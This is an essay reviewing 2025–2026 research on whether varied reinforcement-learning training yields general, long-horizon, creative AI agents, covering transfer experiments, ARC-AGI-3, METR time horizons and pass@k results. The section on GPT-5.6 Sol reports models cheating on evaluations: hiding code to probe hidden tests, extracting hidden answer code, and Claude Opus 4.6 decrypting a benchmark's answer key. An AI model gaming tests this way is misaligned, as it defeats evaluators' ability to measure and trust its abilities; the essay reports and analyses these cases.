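Results from a larger model help explain the difference. On one of the three benchmarks, the model trained in a single harness scored 59.8% in that harness but only 48.1% in unfamiliar ones. After varied training, it scored 59.6% in the first harness and 58.6% in the unfamiliar ones, so it depended much less on the first harness and lost almost nothing there.

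Claude Code is a harder test than the unfamiliar combinations, which still consisted of familiar parts. The smaller model averaged 28.6% on it after practice in one harness and 37.2% after practice in 18. With the same training budget, the 18 chosen combinations produced better results than 18 random ones. They also produced better results than all 243, perhaps because training on all of them gave the model too little practice with each. The experiment is good evidence that varied practice helps an agent adapt to new software. The tasks stayed much the same, so it doesn't show whether varied practice would help with a new science.

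### Training in a general-purpose computer

In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied whether training language models on some subjects improves their performance on others. They gave the models a simulated computer with three tools, for running commands, editing files and submitting answers. The models could install or write any other software they needed. The researchers trained them on questions about encyclopaedia articles, fiction, news, exams and trivia. They put the background material in files, often among unrelated ones, so that the models had to search for it. They then tested the models on mathematics, science and other subjects that the training had not targeted.

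After training on questions about articles, a model with 4 billion parameters improved from 32.5% to 53.3% in mathematics when it had access to a computer. Before training, it had scored 46.0% without the computer, which it used so badly that access lowered its score. About two thirds of the gain only made up for this. Training also reduced the average number of turns it needed per task from nearly 24 to 7.

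Some of the improvement went beyond computer use. The trained model scored 51.0% in mathematics when it answered without the computer, 5 points more than before training, and its answers contained more phrases associated with checking its work. A larger model, which already used the computer well, gained 12 points on long documents. Its other scores changed by no more than about 3 points.

The researchers also compared different kinds of training tasks. These are the smaller model's scores with the computer, in percent:

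| Training tasks | Mathematics | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Following instructions | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 49.3 | 9.4 | 29.0 | 11.2 |
| Mathematics | 51.0 | 60.0 | 13.6 | 37.0 | 15.2 |
| Software | 36.5 | 47.8 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 17.4 |
| Questions about files | 53.3 | 63.3 | 13.2 | 38.7 | 12.8 |

Training on software tasks raised the software score but did little to improve scores in most other subjects, and the chemistry score fell slightly. Developers who rely heavily on programming tasks, as Xiaomi does, may therefore see little improvement in other subjects. Training on questions about ordinary documents improved mathematics more than training on mathematics problems did, as long as the model could use the computer.

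### When one field helps another

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, use an approximation that explains how training in one field can help or harm another. For each field, the gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. Training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. If gᵢ is the gradient for the field in training, gⱼ the gradient for another field and η the size of the step, then

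change in error in field j ≈ −η (gᵢ · gⱼ)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. In a network with only two parameters, if the gradient is (3, 1) for mathematics and (2, 2) for coding, the product is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8, so training on mathematics also reduces the coding error. If the gradient for conversation is (−1, 2), the product is −1, and training on mathematics makes conversation slightly worse. If the product is zero, training on one task has no effect on the other.

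In experiments, training on one kind of task has improved other skills, left them unchanged, or made them worse. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter base model on mathematics alone, one by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and another by imitating a stronger model's solutions. Reinforcement learning raised the score on hard science questions from 42.6% to 57.7% and on programming from 29.7% to 40.6%, and left instruction following almost unchanged at about 70%. Imitation helped nearly as much with science, but the programming score fell to 21.9% and instruction following to 42.3%. Reinforcement learning also changed the model's internal activity and choice of words less, which may explain why it did less damage.

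Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They compared 18 published models with the same models before reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by 2.87% on average in the fields the models were trained on and fell by 3.19% in other fields. Because these models differed in many ways, the researchers also trained three copies of one small model, one on mathematics, one on programming and one on other subjects that depend on knowledge, using 40,000 problems for each. Training on mathematics improved performance in programming and vice versa, but neither improved performance in law, finance or medicine.

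The different starting points may account for part of the disagreement. Huan and colleagues started from a base model that had not learned to answer questions in the expected form, so almost any training could help. Its score on a planning test rose from 10.7% to over 65% with either training method, although it was trained only on mathematics. It probably had more ability at the start than its answers showed. Hu and colleagues chose models that could already follow instructions, so there was less room for this kind of easy improvement.

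The experiments also disagree about how much training on mathematics helps with other subjects. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports strong transfer from mathematics, moderate transfer from science and hardly any from logic puzzles. Yang and colleagues tested six fields and found that mathematics was among those that helped the others least. Training on mathematics raised the score on simulation problems by only 5 points, compared with 14.6 for training on tables. According to *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), mathematics helps with puzzles but often makes programming worse. Transfer probably depends on the model and the particular problems as well as on the subject.

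Training on one task can make a model worse at another. *Gym-V* (2026), which describes a set of visual puzzles and games, reports that training on FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, lowered scores on the number game 2048. Its explanation is that training can teach a default strategy that fails on other tasks.

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, training on a random mixture of fields produced higher scores in every field than training on any single field, including the one being tested. Scores rose further when the researchers estimated the products of gradients during training and gave the model more practice in fields whose updates also helped the others. This method scored up to 2.8 points higher than one that chose fields only by how much the model was currently learning from them. *CARE-RL* (2026) compares a single model for mathematics, chat and instruction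 following with three specialists. The single model scored 62.9 in mathematics against the specialist's 61.7, and 46.9 in chat against 45.1, but was half a point behind in instruction following. However, it needed a method designed to reduce conflicts between the fields. With ordinary training on one field after another, the model lost about a fifth of what it had gained in the first field.

Similarly, outside language, *Vintix II* (2026) found that a model trained to control systems in ten domains matched or outperformed models trained on a single domain, with the same amount of data per domain. These results support Cotra's claim that training one network on many tasks can improve its performance on each of them. But most of the tests use fields that were in the training mixture, and a scientist also has to deal with unfamiliar fields.

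### ARC-AGI-3 and unfamiliar puzzles

ARC-AGI-3 tests how a model handles simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to try actions, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50% (as later rescored).

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7% under the standard conditions, where it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% in a second setup, which preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI had described the effect of such memory on GPT-5.6 Sol in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% under the standard conditions, TNW's *OpenAI's AGI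 number came from a harness, not the model* cautions against comparing that score with Astra's 99.9%. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, which is still a large rise.

Astra also learned quickly. Before the release, ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they needed to complete each level. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in efficiency, because a program can solve a puzzle by trying everything and still be a poor learner. In its notes, Astra used a shorthand it had invented for the positions of objects, the rules and its plans.

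These results are hard to reconcile with the view that a model trained this way can only repeat stored solutions. But they cannot show that the diversity of its training was responsible, because OpenAI has not published the training data. Astra may be better because it is a more capable model overall or because it reasons for longer. It may also have practised on many similar games, since ARC Prize lets anyone play a public set. If so, the results would still show that it can learn new rules, but the transfer would be from some puzzle games to others.

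To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to train the same model with the same amount of computation on narrower and broader sets of tasks, and to know that neither set contained such games. Even then, the games differ from research in having fixed rules and a definite end. ARC Prize calls Astra's performance meaningful progress towards generalisation, but says it is not claiming the model has general intelligence.

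### Would a good learner need so much practice?

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, objected that developers' spending suggests their models generalise poorly. Developers pay a whole industry to build environments in which models practise using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. People don't go through a special training phase for every program they might need. He argues that if AI will soon learn on the job as people do, this preparation is pointless, and that if it won't, AI that can do most human work is not close.

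Patel illustrates the problem with a biologist who has to decide whether dots on her slides are macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel thinks this misses why human workers are valuable. Another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the next day the biologist has a different small task that also depends on local knowledge. Nobody could build a training process for every such task, but a colleague can explain the task to a new employee and correct a few mistakes.

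One answer is that it is cheaper to teach a model a common skill once and copy it than to have every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools but not for skills that matter in only one company. His inference from spending has another weakness, because Cotra's argument implies that developers will need a great many varied tasks to produce general skill. They could therefore buy these tasks whether or not they believe that models will generalise. Patel's objection is more convincing if developers still have to add each new skill after many years of such training.

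A reader's reply to the essay suggests that training in enough varied environments might teach models to act competently in general, much as pretraining gave them common sense. A model that had practised in thousands of different settings could enter a new one, explore it, take notes and work out what to do. It would still have learned less efficiently than a person during training, but it would then need little experience to learn each new task. Most of the transfer experiments measure how well a model does a new task without practising it first. A more direct test of the reader's idea would measure how much experience a model needs to master a new kind of task, and whether that amount falls as its training becomes more varied.

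### Learning on the job in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 comes close to measuring the first half of this. Astra learned each game while playing it, with no change to its parameters, and usually needed less experience than a person. This is the best evidence so far for the reply, although it doesn't show whether varied training was the reason. The games are also short. People in ARC Prize's tests attempted about nine in 90 minutes, while a new employee may take months to learn how an office works.

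Memory becomes a limit when an agent works for months. Astra dropped from nearly 99% to 62.7% when it had to rely on its own notes, with the same reasoning setting, which suggests how much it can lose even in a simple game. The largest models can handle about a million tokens at once, or only seven to nine attempts of the average length in Xiaomi's run. The agent therefore has to decide which parts of its experience to keep, and it may not know in advance which details will matter.

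Changing the model's parameters would make its learning more permanent. Cursor already does this with its coding model, but most developers still release a fixed one. Patel expected companies to present an early form of continual learning in 2026 but thought reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years. Cursor's method is closer to that early form than to the way an employee improves after a single correction, because Cursor combines the reactions of many users before it updates the model.

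The reader replies that many copies could together make up for this inefficiency. Even if a model needed a thousand times as much experience as a person, tens of thousands of copies could collect it quickly, and the developer could train all of them on it. Other copies could identify missing skills and build environments for practicing them, as agents already do for some training tasks. This would suit work that many customers need in a similar form, such as bookkeeping. The reader concedes that it would not work for winning a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand wars. It would also do little for Patel's biologist if her laboratory's slides are unlike everyone else's. The model would then have to learn from those slides and her corrections, as a new colleague would.

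## Whether training produces creative planning over long tasks

Alex would have to plan as well as learn. Developing a new kind of battery might take a year of experiments, and an AI that needed daily instructions from a person would not automate much of that work. Cotra assumed that Alex could find clever and unexpected ways to reach difficult long-term goals, even in situations very different from its training.

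### What counts as planning

A chess program is planning, in a simple sense, when it searches ahead. It represents the positions its moves could lead to, compares them, and picks the most promising move. If the opponent replies unexpectedly, the program searches again from the new position. Researchers can check whether a language model does the same things: whether it represents a later step before reaching it, compares ways of getting there, and changes course when one fails.

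A good result doesn't prove that a model planned. A model trained on thousands of bug repairs may write the next one line by line from learned patterns. A written plan is also weak evidence, because a model can list sensible steps and then ignore them. A more informative test is to change something that matters only later in the task. Suppose an agent intends to use a set of measurements in the ninth step of a project and learns during the second step that they are lost. If it is planning, it should change the third step, perhaps by starting to collect new measurements.

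Creative planning also requires the agent to find a plan it has not practised. A chess program can do this, but its programmers gave it the rules, the goal and usually the search method. Alex would have to work out for itself which actions were worth considering.

### Why Cotra expected it

Cotra expected Magma's engineers to include many training tasks designed to require long-range planning and unusual solutions. Magma is trying to automate science, and finding a way to a difficult goal is among the most useful things a scientist does, so the engineers would not be satisfied with the training if Alex couldn't do it. Rewards based on results, as in Xiaomi's security tasks, would help because an unforeseen solution that works earns as much as a familiar one.

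She recognised that transformative AI might not need a single good planner. In Eric Drexler's proposal, Comprehensive AI Services, many models each do a limited job, and only the collection as a whole can plan in general. But she thought that if baseline HFDT produced a transformative model, that model would very likely be able to plan across about as wide a range of subjects as people can. She had the impression that researchers optimistic about HFDT expected this too.

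Developers do not always get the skills they want. They have long wanted models that don't make things up, but *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) noted in March that this problem was still unsolved, although OpenAI's chief executive had said it would be solved by then. Cotra's argument therefore also needs a reason to think that training can produce the skills developers want.

### How long tasks can teach a model to check its work

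The update rule provides one. Suppose that a model gets each step of a task right 95% of the time and that a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. In half of its attempts it happens to check its work, and the checks catch and repair four out of five mistakes, which raises the success rate per step to 99%. Over n steps the chance of passing is 0.95ⁿ without checking and 0.99ⁿ with it. The last column shows the average advantage of the attempts with checking, calculated as Xiaomi does, by subtracting the group's mean reward:

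| Steps in the task | Passes without checking | Passes with checking | Average advantage of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | +0.02 |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | +0.15 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | +0.18 |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 0.004% | practically 0 |

Training on a ten-step task makes a model check its work more often, even if nobody rewards checking directly, because attempts that include checking pass more often. A one-step task reinforces checking only weakly. At 1,000 steps, nearly every attempt fails and the model learns almost nothing, which is one reason learning from long episodes is inefficient.

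Training can encourage backtracking in the same way. When a repair fails its tests, an attempt that returns to the last working version may succeed more often than one that keeps patching a bad idea. Decomposition, or splitting a task into parts, helps because a programmer or model can test each part separately and find a mistake before building on it.

These numbers are invented, and mistakes in real projects are not independent of each other. But the explanation fits what METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Agents often seemed to have the skills and knowledge for single steps but to struggle to string many together. The explanation also fits the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which a small model used more phrases associated with checking after it had practised finding information in files.

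For this to happen, the model must already check its work in some attempts, perhaps because it has read many records of people debugging. The checks must also be able to find problems. A model can run a program to see whether it crashes, but rereading a research proposal may not reveal that the idea is dull.

### Planning inside a network

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers found a small example of planning inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". They found activity in the network that represented two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", before the model had written any of the second line. The model then wrote a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit".

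The researchers changed this activity to test whether it affected the line. When they suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line, which ended in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a sensible line that led up to "green" and no longer rhymed. The model had therefore chosen the last word in advance and adjusted the earlier words to lead to it. This is good evidence that it represented a future step, and the two candidate words suggest that it had more than one option.

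The plan covered only one line of verse, though, and reinforcement learning may have contributed little to it. A network that anticipates the rhyme can more accurately predict the words leading up to it, so pretraining alone would encourage this kind of planning.

A later test measured how much work a model can do without writing out its reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), before answering. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task can take a person before Astra, answering directly, solves only half of such tasks. The estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes from mathematics tasks alone. The researchers had earlier predicted that models would not reach 30 minutes until the end of the decade.

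Astra improved clearly on tasks that require sequential steps, such as looking up an item that points to a second item, which points to a third. The estimate is rough because Astra came close to the maximum score on the whole collection. The result means that the lack of a written plan is poor evidence that a model has no plan. But the researchers measured answers, and we can't tell from a correct answer whether the network compared several options or followed one practised procedure.

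For a long project, much of the plan would be in the agent's notes and files, outside the network. The notes ARC Prize saw Astra keep during the ARC-AGI-3 games are a simple example. Researchers can read such notes without any special technique, but they still have to find out whether the agent acts on them.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of progress on long tasks. METR's researchers give models a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long a skilled person takes to do each one. They then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures, which one can write as

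P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, this chance is 50% for any k. If h is 16 hours and k is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 4-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

In May 2026 METR reported a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the hours measure how long a person takes, not how long the model can work, and that the model may take much more or less time. The figure also doesn't mean that the model is reliable at that length. Kirgis considers a 50% chance of success on a six-hour task essentially useless, because a project often depends on several such tasks. If three tasks are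 independent, the chance of completing all of them is 12.5% at 50% per task and 51% at 80% per task.

METR gave only a lower bound because its collection had too few tasks that were hard enough. METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them would take a person at least eight hours. METR had timed people on just 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The uncertainty was already large for weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. With the new collection, GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

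A doubling of the horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from the 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On this analysis, some of the early growth on METR's chart looks more impressive than it was, but this objection doesn't apply to the later growth from half an hour to many hours.

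### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, cheating also complicated the measurement. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had evaluated using the same simple agent software. METR defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow. In some attempts, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would later have to pass. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

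The estimated horizon depends on how one counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, the standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, because leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The standard method may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting cheating as success measures a different ability. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models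 and could not fully automate AI research.

The cheating is evidence of planning. Submitting code to learn about a hidden test, and then using what it reveals, requires an early action that is useful only because of a later one. Kirgis describes a longer example that Anthropic had reported. While Claude Opus 4.6 was searching the web for the answer to a test question, it began to suspect that the question was artificial. It looked through known benchmarks until it identified the right one, then decrypted the answer key. Nobody had suggested this approach, and the model switched to it after ordinary searching failed. Such behaviour fits Cotra's description of a creative and unexpected plan.

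### The November 2026 measurement

METR released more open-ended tests in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier collection. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This is the strongest evidence so far that this length kept growing beyond what the earlier collection could measure.

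Models did worse on tests that required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both tasks probably take much less than a week, so their length doesn't explain the failures. The models seem to have had trouble recognising good work when no program could check it.

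### Shorter horizons in everyday work

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons measured on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 4 hours in early 2026, meaning it succeeded 80% of the time at tasks of that length. Naam compared such figures with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how often AI succeeds at tasks their employees give it. The 80% horizon was about 9 minutes at Google. At OpenAI it was about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted for unclear or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

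The horizons that Naam derives from recent models' benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap comes from METR's method, which uses the time a generally skilled programmer needs. Someone who already knows the code may be up to ten times faster, which would still leave a three- to fourfold difference. Naam also reports that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, which a fixed difference between experts and newcomers cannot explain.

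Naam's comparison is a good reason not to equate a week on METR's chart with a week of office work. It is weaker evidence about planning, because an agent that fails at a 16-minute task probably didn't fail for lack of a long-term plan. The agent may not have known which version of a file a colleague meant, or what the colleague had already tried. Those are serious weaknesses in an employee, but better instructions and access to the right information could fix some of them without any improvement in planning.

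### Mathematics and research

Unsolved mathematics problems test creativity more directly, since a model cannot have memorised a solution that nobody has found. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set contains 68 of the open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of them (3%) on a fixed budget, and might have solved more with a larger one.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*, a newsletter from late November, that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He writes that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If mathematicians confirm that the formal statement matches the hypothesis and that the proof is complete, it would be hard to deny that AI can contribute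 to highly creative work. But it would still be unclear how much of the strategy came from Claude rather than Alpöge. The problem also had a precise goal and a way to check every step, which most scientific questions lack.

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on more open-ended research by asking them to investigate the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents handled the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may be strict judges of alternatives to their own work. Still, the outcome matches METR's finding about evaluations, in that the agents could build what a project needed but did not produce research that experts valued.

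The AI companies' own figures also suggest that agents carry out work more than they direct it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use agents. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and that agents rarely did high-level planning. The share that needed help would presumably be higher if failed tasks were counted.

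METR's researchers studied internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises their conclusion that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate was also very uncertain. Employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because employees gave their answers little thought and speeding up one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

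Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. Even if METR's estimate is right, it doesn't show that the models plan the research. Staff told METR that AI contributed mainly as an assistant, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. A team can work twice as fast because agents write its code and run its experiments, even if people still decide which experiments to run.

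### Pursuing a goal for months

In all the successful tasks above, somebody chose the goal for the agent, and there was usually a way to tell when the agent had reached it. One can object that a scientist's hardest decisions come before and between such tasks. She has to notice that a result is strange, decide whether it deserves six months of work, and abandon the idea if it turns out to be uninteresting. An agent could keep getting better at week-long programming tasks without learning to make these decisions.

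Part of the objection goes beyond what Cotra's argument requires, since Alex doesn't need to choose its own ultimate goals. Magma can tell it to find a better battery. People set OpenAI's research priorities, but that doesn't prove its models couldn't, because a company has reasons to have people make such decisions even if a model would make them well. Alex would still have to choose the intermediate goals, such as which material to investigate next, and that takes much the same judgment.

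How much this matters depends on whether the agent can recognise its failures. Suppose a month-long project has four week-long parts, and the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. If it gets one try at each part, its chance of finishing the project is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If it can tell when a part has failed and try again up to three times, its chance of completing each part rises to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, and its chance of finishing the project rises to about 77%. The retries would take extra time and computation, but the agent would not need to get better at the week-long tasks.

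For software with good tests, this makes month-long projects look like an extension of what agents already do. Kirgis describes an experiment that offers a little direct evidence of persistence, in which leading models had ten hours and one graphics processor to improve small language models. Claude Opus 4.6, which could measure its progress throughout, raised the small models' average benchmark score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The versions trained by the small models' own developers, with far greater resources, averaged 51.1%.

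The calculation is much less encouraging when the agent cannot tell a good result from a bad one. If it accepts a worthless experiment in the first week, it may spend the other three building on it, and being able to retry doesn't help. METR's judgment tests and the rejected papers suggest that this was still a common problem in 2026. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about an OpenAI model released after those tests. He says it can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, though this is only one commentator's impression.

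Reinforcement learning could in principle improve this judgment too, by rewarding agents for choosing projects that turn out well. But developers would need many finished projects to tell good choices from lucky ones.

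## What more reinforcement learning adds and what it costs

Rewarding agents for choosing good projects would take much more reinforcement learning than developers do now, on much longer attempts. Whether that is worth the money depends on what the training adds to a model. OpenAI suggested in 2022, based on a very small run, that reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a base model can already do. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) notes that OpenAI has since used more than ten times as much computation on reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Many researchers still hold a version of the 2022 view, that reinforcement learning makes a model use its abilities more reliably but gives it no new ones.

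### Counting successes over many attempts

The dispute turns on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 2%, a pass@10 of 18% and a pass@256 of more than 99%. Pass@1 is the success rate a user can expect from a single answer, while pass@256 is closer to a measure of whether the model can find a solution at all.

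Training can raise one and lower the other. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. Reinforcement learning raises the rate for A to 90%, but the model drops the unusual approach that occasionally solved B, so the rate for B falls to zero. The averages over the two problems are:

| Attempts allowed | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
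| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 256 | Almost 100% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on questions about images gave similar results. When the researchers trained a model themselves, its first-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell.

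A model with hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem may guess the right number. The researchers therefore read the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. Guessing probably doesn't explain the programming results either, because a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by luck.

Models that had learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning did better than their base models, however many attempts both were allowed. Yue and colleagues concluded that imitation can add new ways of reasoning and that the reinforcement learning they studied had not. This matters for HFDT because a developer with the world's strongest model has no stronger one to imitate. If reinforcement learning only made known solutions more likely, the model would stop improving once it found them reliably.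 But Yue and colleagues didn't claim this of all reinforcement learning. They suggested that the methods of the time explored too little, and that the models had not practised over many turns in an environment, as agents now do.

### Longer training and harder problems

A language model gives almost every possible text at least a tiny probability, so in a strict sense it can already write any proof. Whether it "can" solve a problem therefore depends on how many attempts it gets. Even 256 failures in a row show only that the success rate is probably below about 1.2%. If training raises that rate from one in a million to one in two, the model has in practice gained a new ability.

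In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers tested a much longer training run. They trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, for about 16,000 GPU-hours (GPUs are the chips used to train AI models). The training set had 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The researchers periodically reset the starting point for the drift penalty, which let the model move further from where it began. Its first-attempt scores improved by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

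This line of models is called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), and its developers argued that base models catch up only in fields where they were already well trained. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Invisible Leash?* with up to 16,384 attempts per question. On a hard network-colouring puzzle, ProRL solved 96% of the questions at the first attempt, while its base model solved 12%. With 2,048 attempts per question, both solved all of them.

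On some other puzzles, ProRL kept its lead however many attempts the researchers allowed. Wu and colleagues tested its second version on 3,404 questions. It solved 48 that the starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. The other models they tested also lost more questions than they gained, usually by a smaller margin.

The losses and the gains may have different causes. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model's answers less varied when it continues on problems the model already solves. This lowers pass@256 whatever else the model learns. When the researchers trained only on the hardest group of problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks.

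They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training. That result should be treated with some caution, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 40% chance of solving it in a second set of 256 attempts with no training. The overall rise in pass@256 doesn't have this weakness.

In a small study from November 2026, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta followed a model with about a billion parameters through 13 stages of training on school mathematics. Accuracy at the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They concluded that training had only sharpened existing knowledge, partly because they found no improvement in how the network represented mistakes in reasoning. On that view pass@256 should not have risen, but it had so little room to rise that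 the result is weak evidence for either side.

### New combinations of old skills

Much of what people call a new ability is a combination of skills they already had. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented operations on strings of letters so that the model could not have seen the answers before. For instance, if f reverses a word and g doubles each letter, applying f and then g turns "cat" into "ttaacc".

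The model first learned the operations one at a time. Reinforcement learning on some pairs of operations then taught it to apply pairs it had not practised, and chains of three or more. The skill carried over to a different task as long as the model knew that task's basic operations. Training it to predict the same data had none of these effects. In their summary, Yuan and colleagues add that practising single operations was not enough and that the model had to be rewarded for combining them.

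Other experiments also found that practicing skills separately is a poor way to teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately mostly failed when a problem needed both, and scored near zero on problems that needed a new kind of strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model rewarded for solving chains of three to five small algebra problems improved only if it had earlier imitated worked examples with two parts. This conflicts with the results on strings, where reinforcement learning could start from single skills. Perhaps without those examples the algebra model never solved a whole chain, so there was nothing to reinforce.

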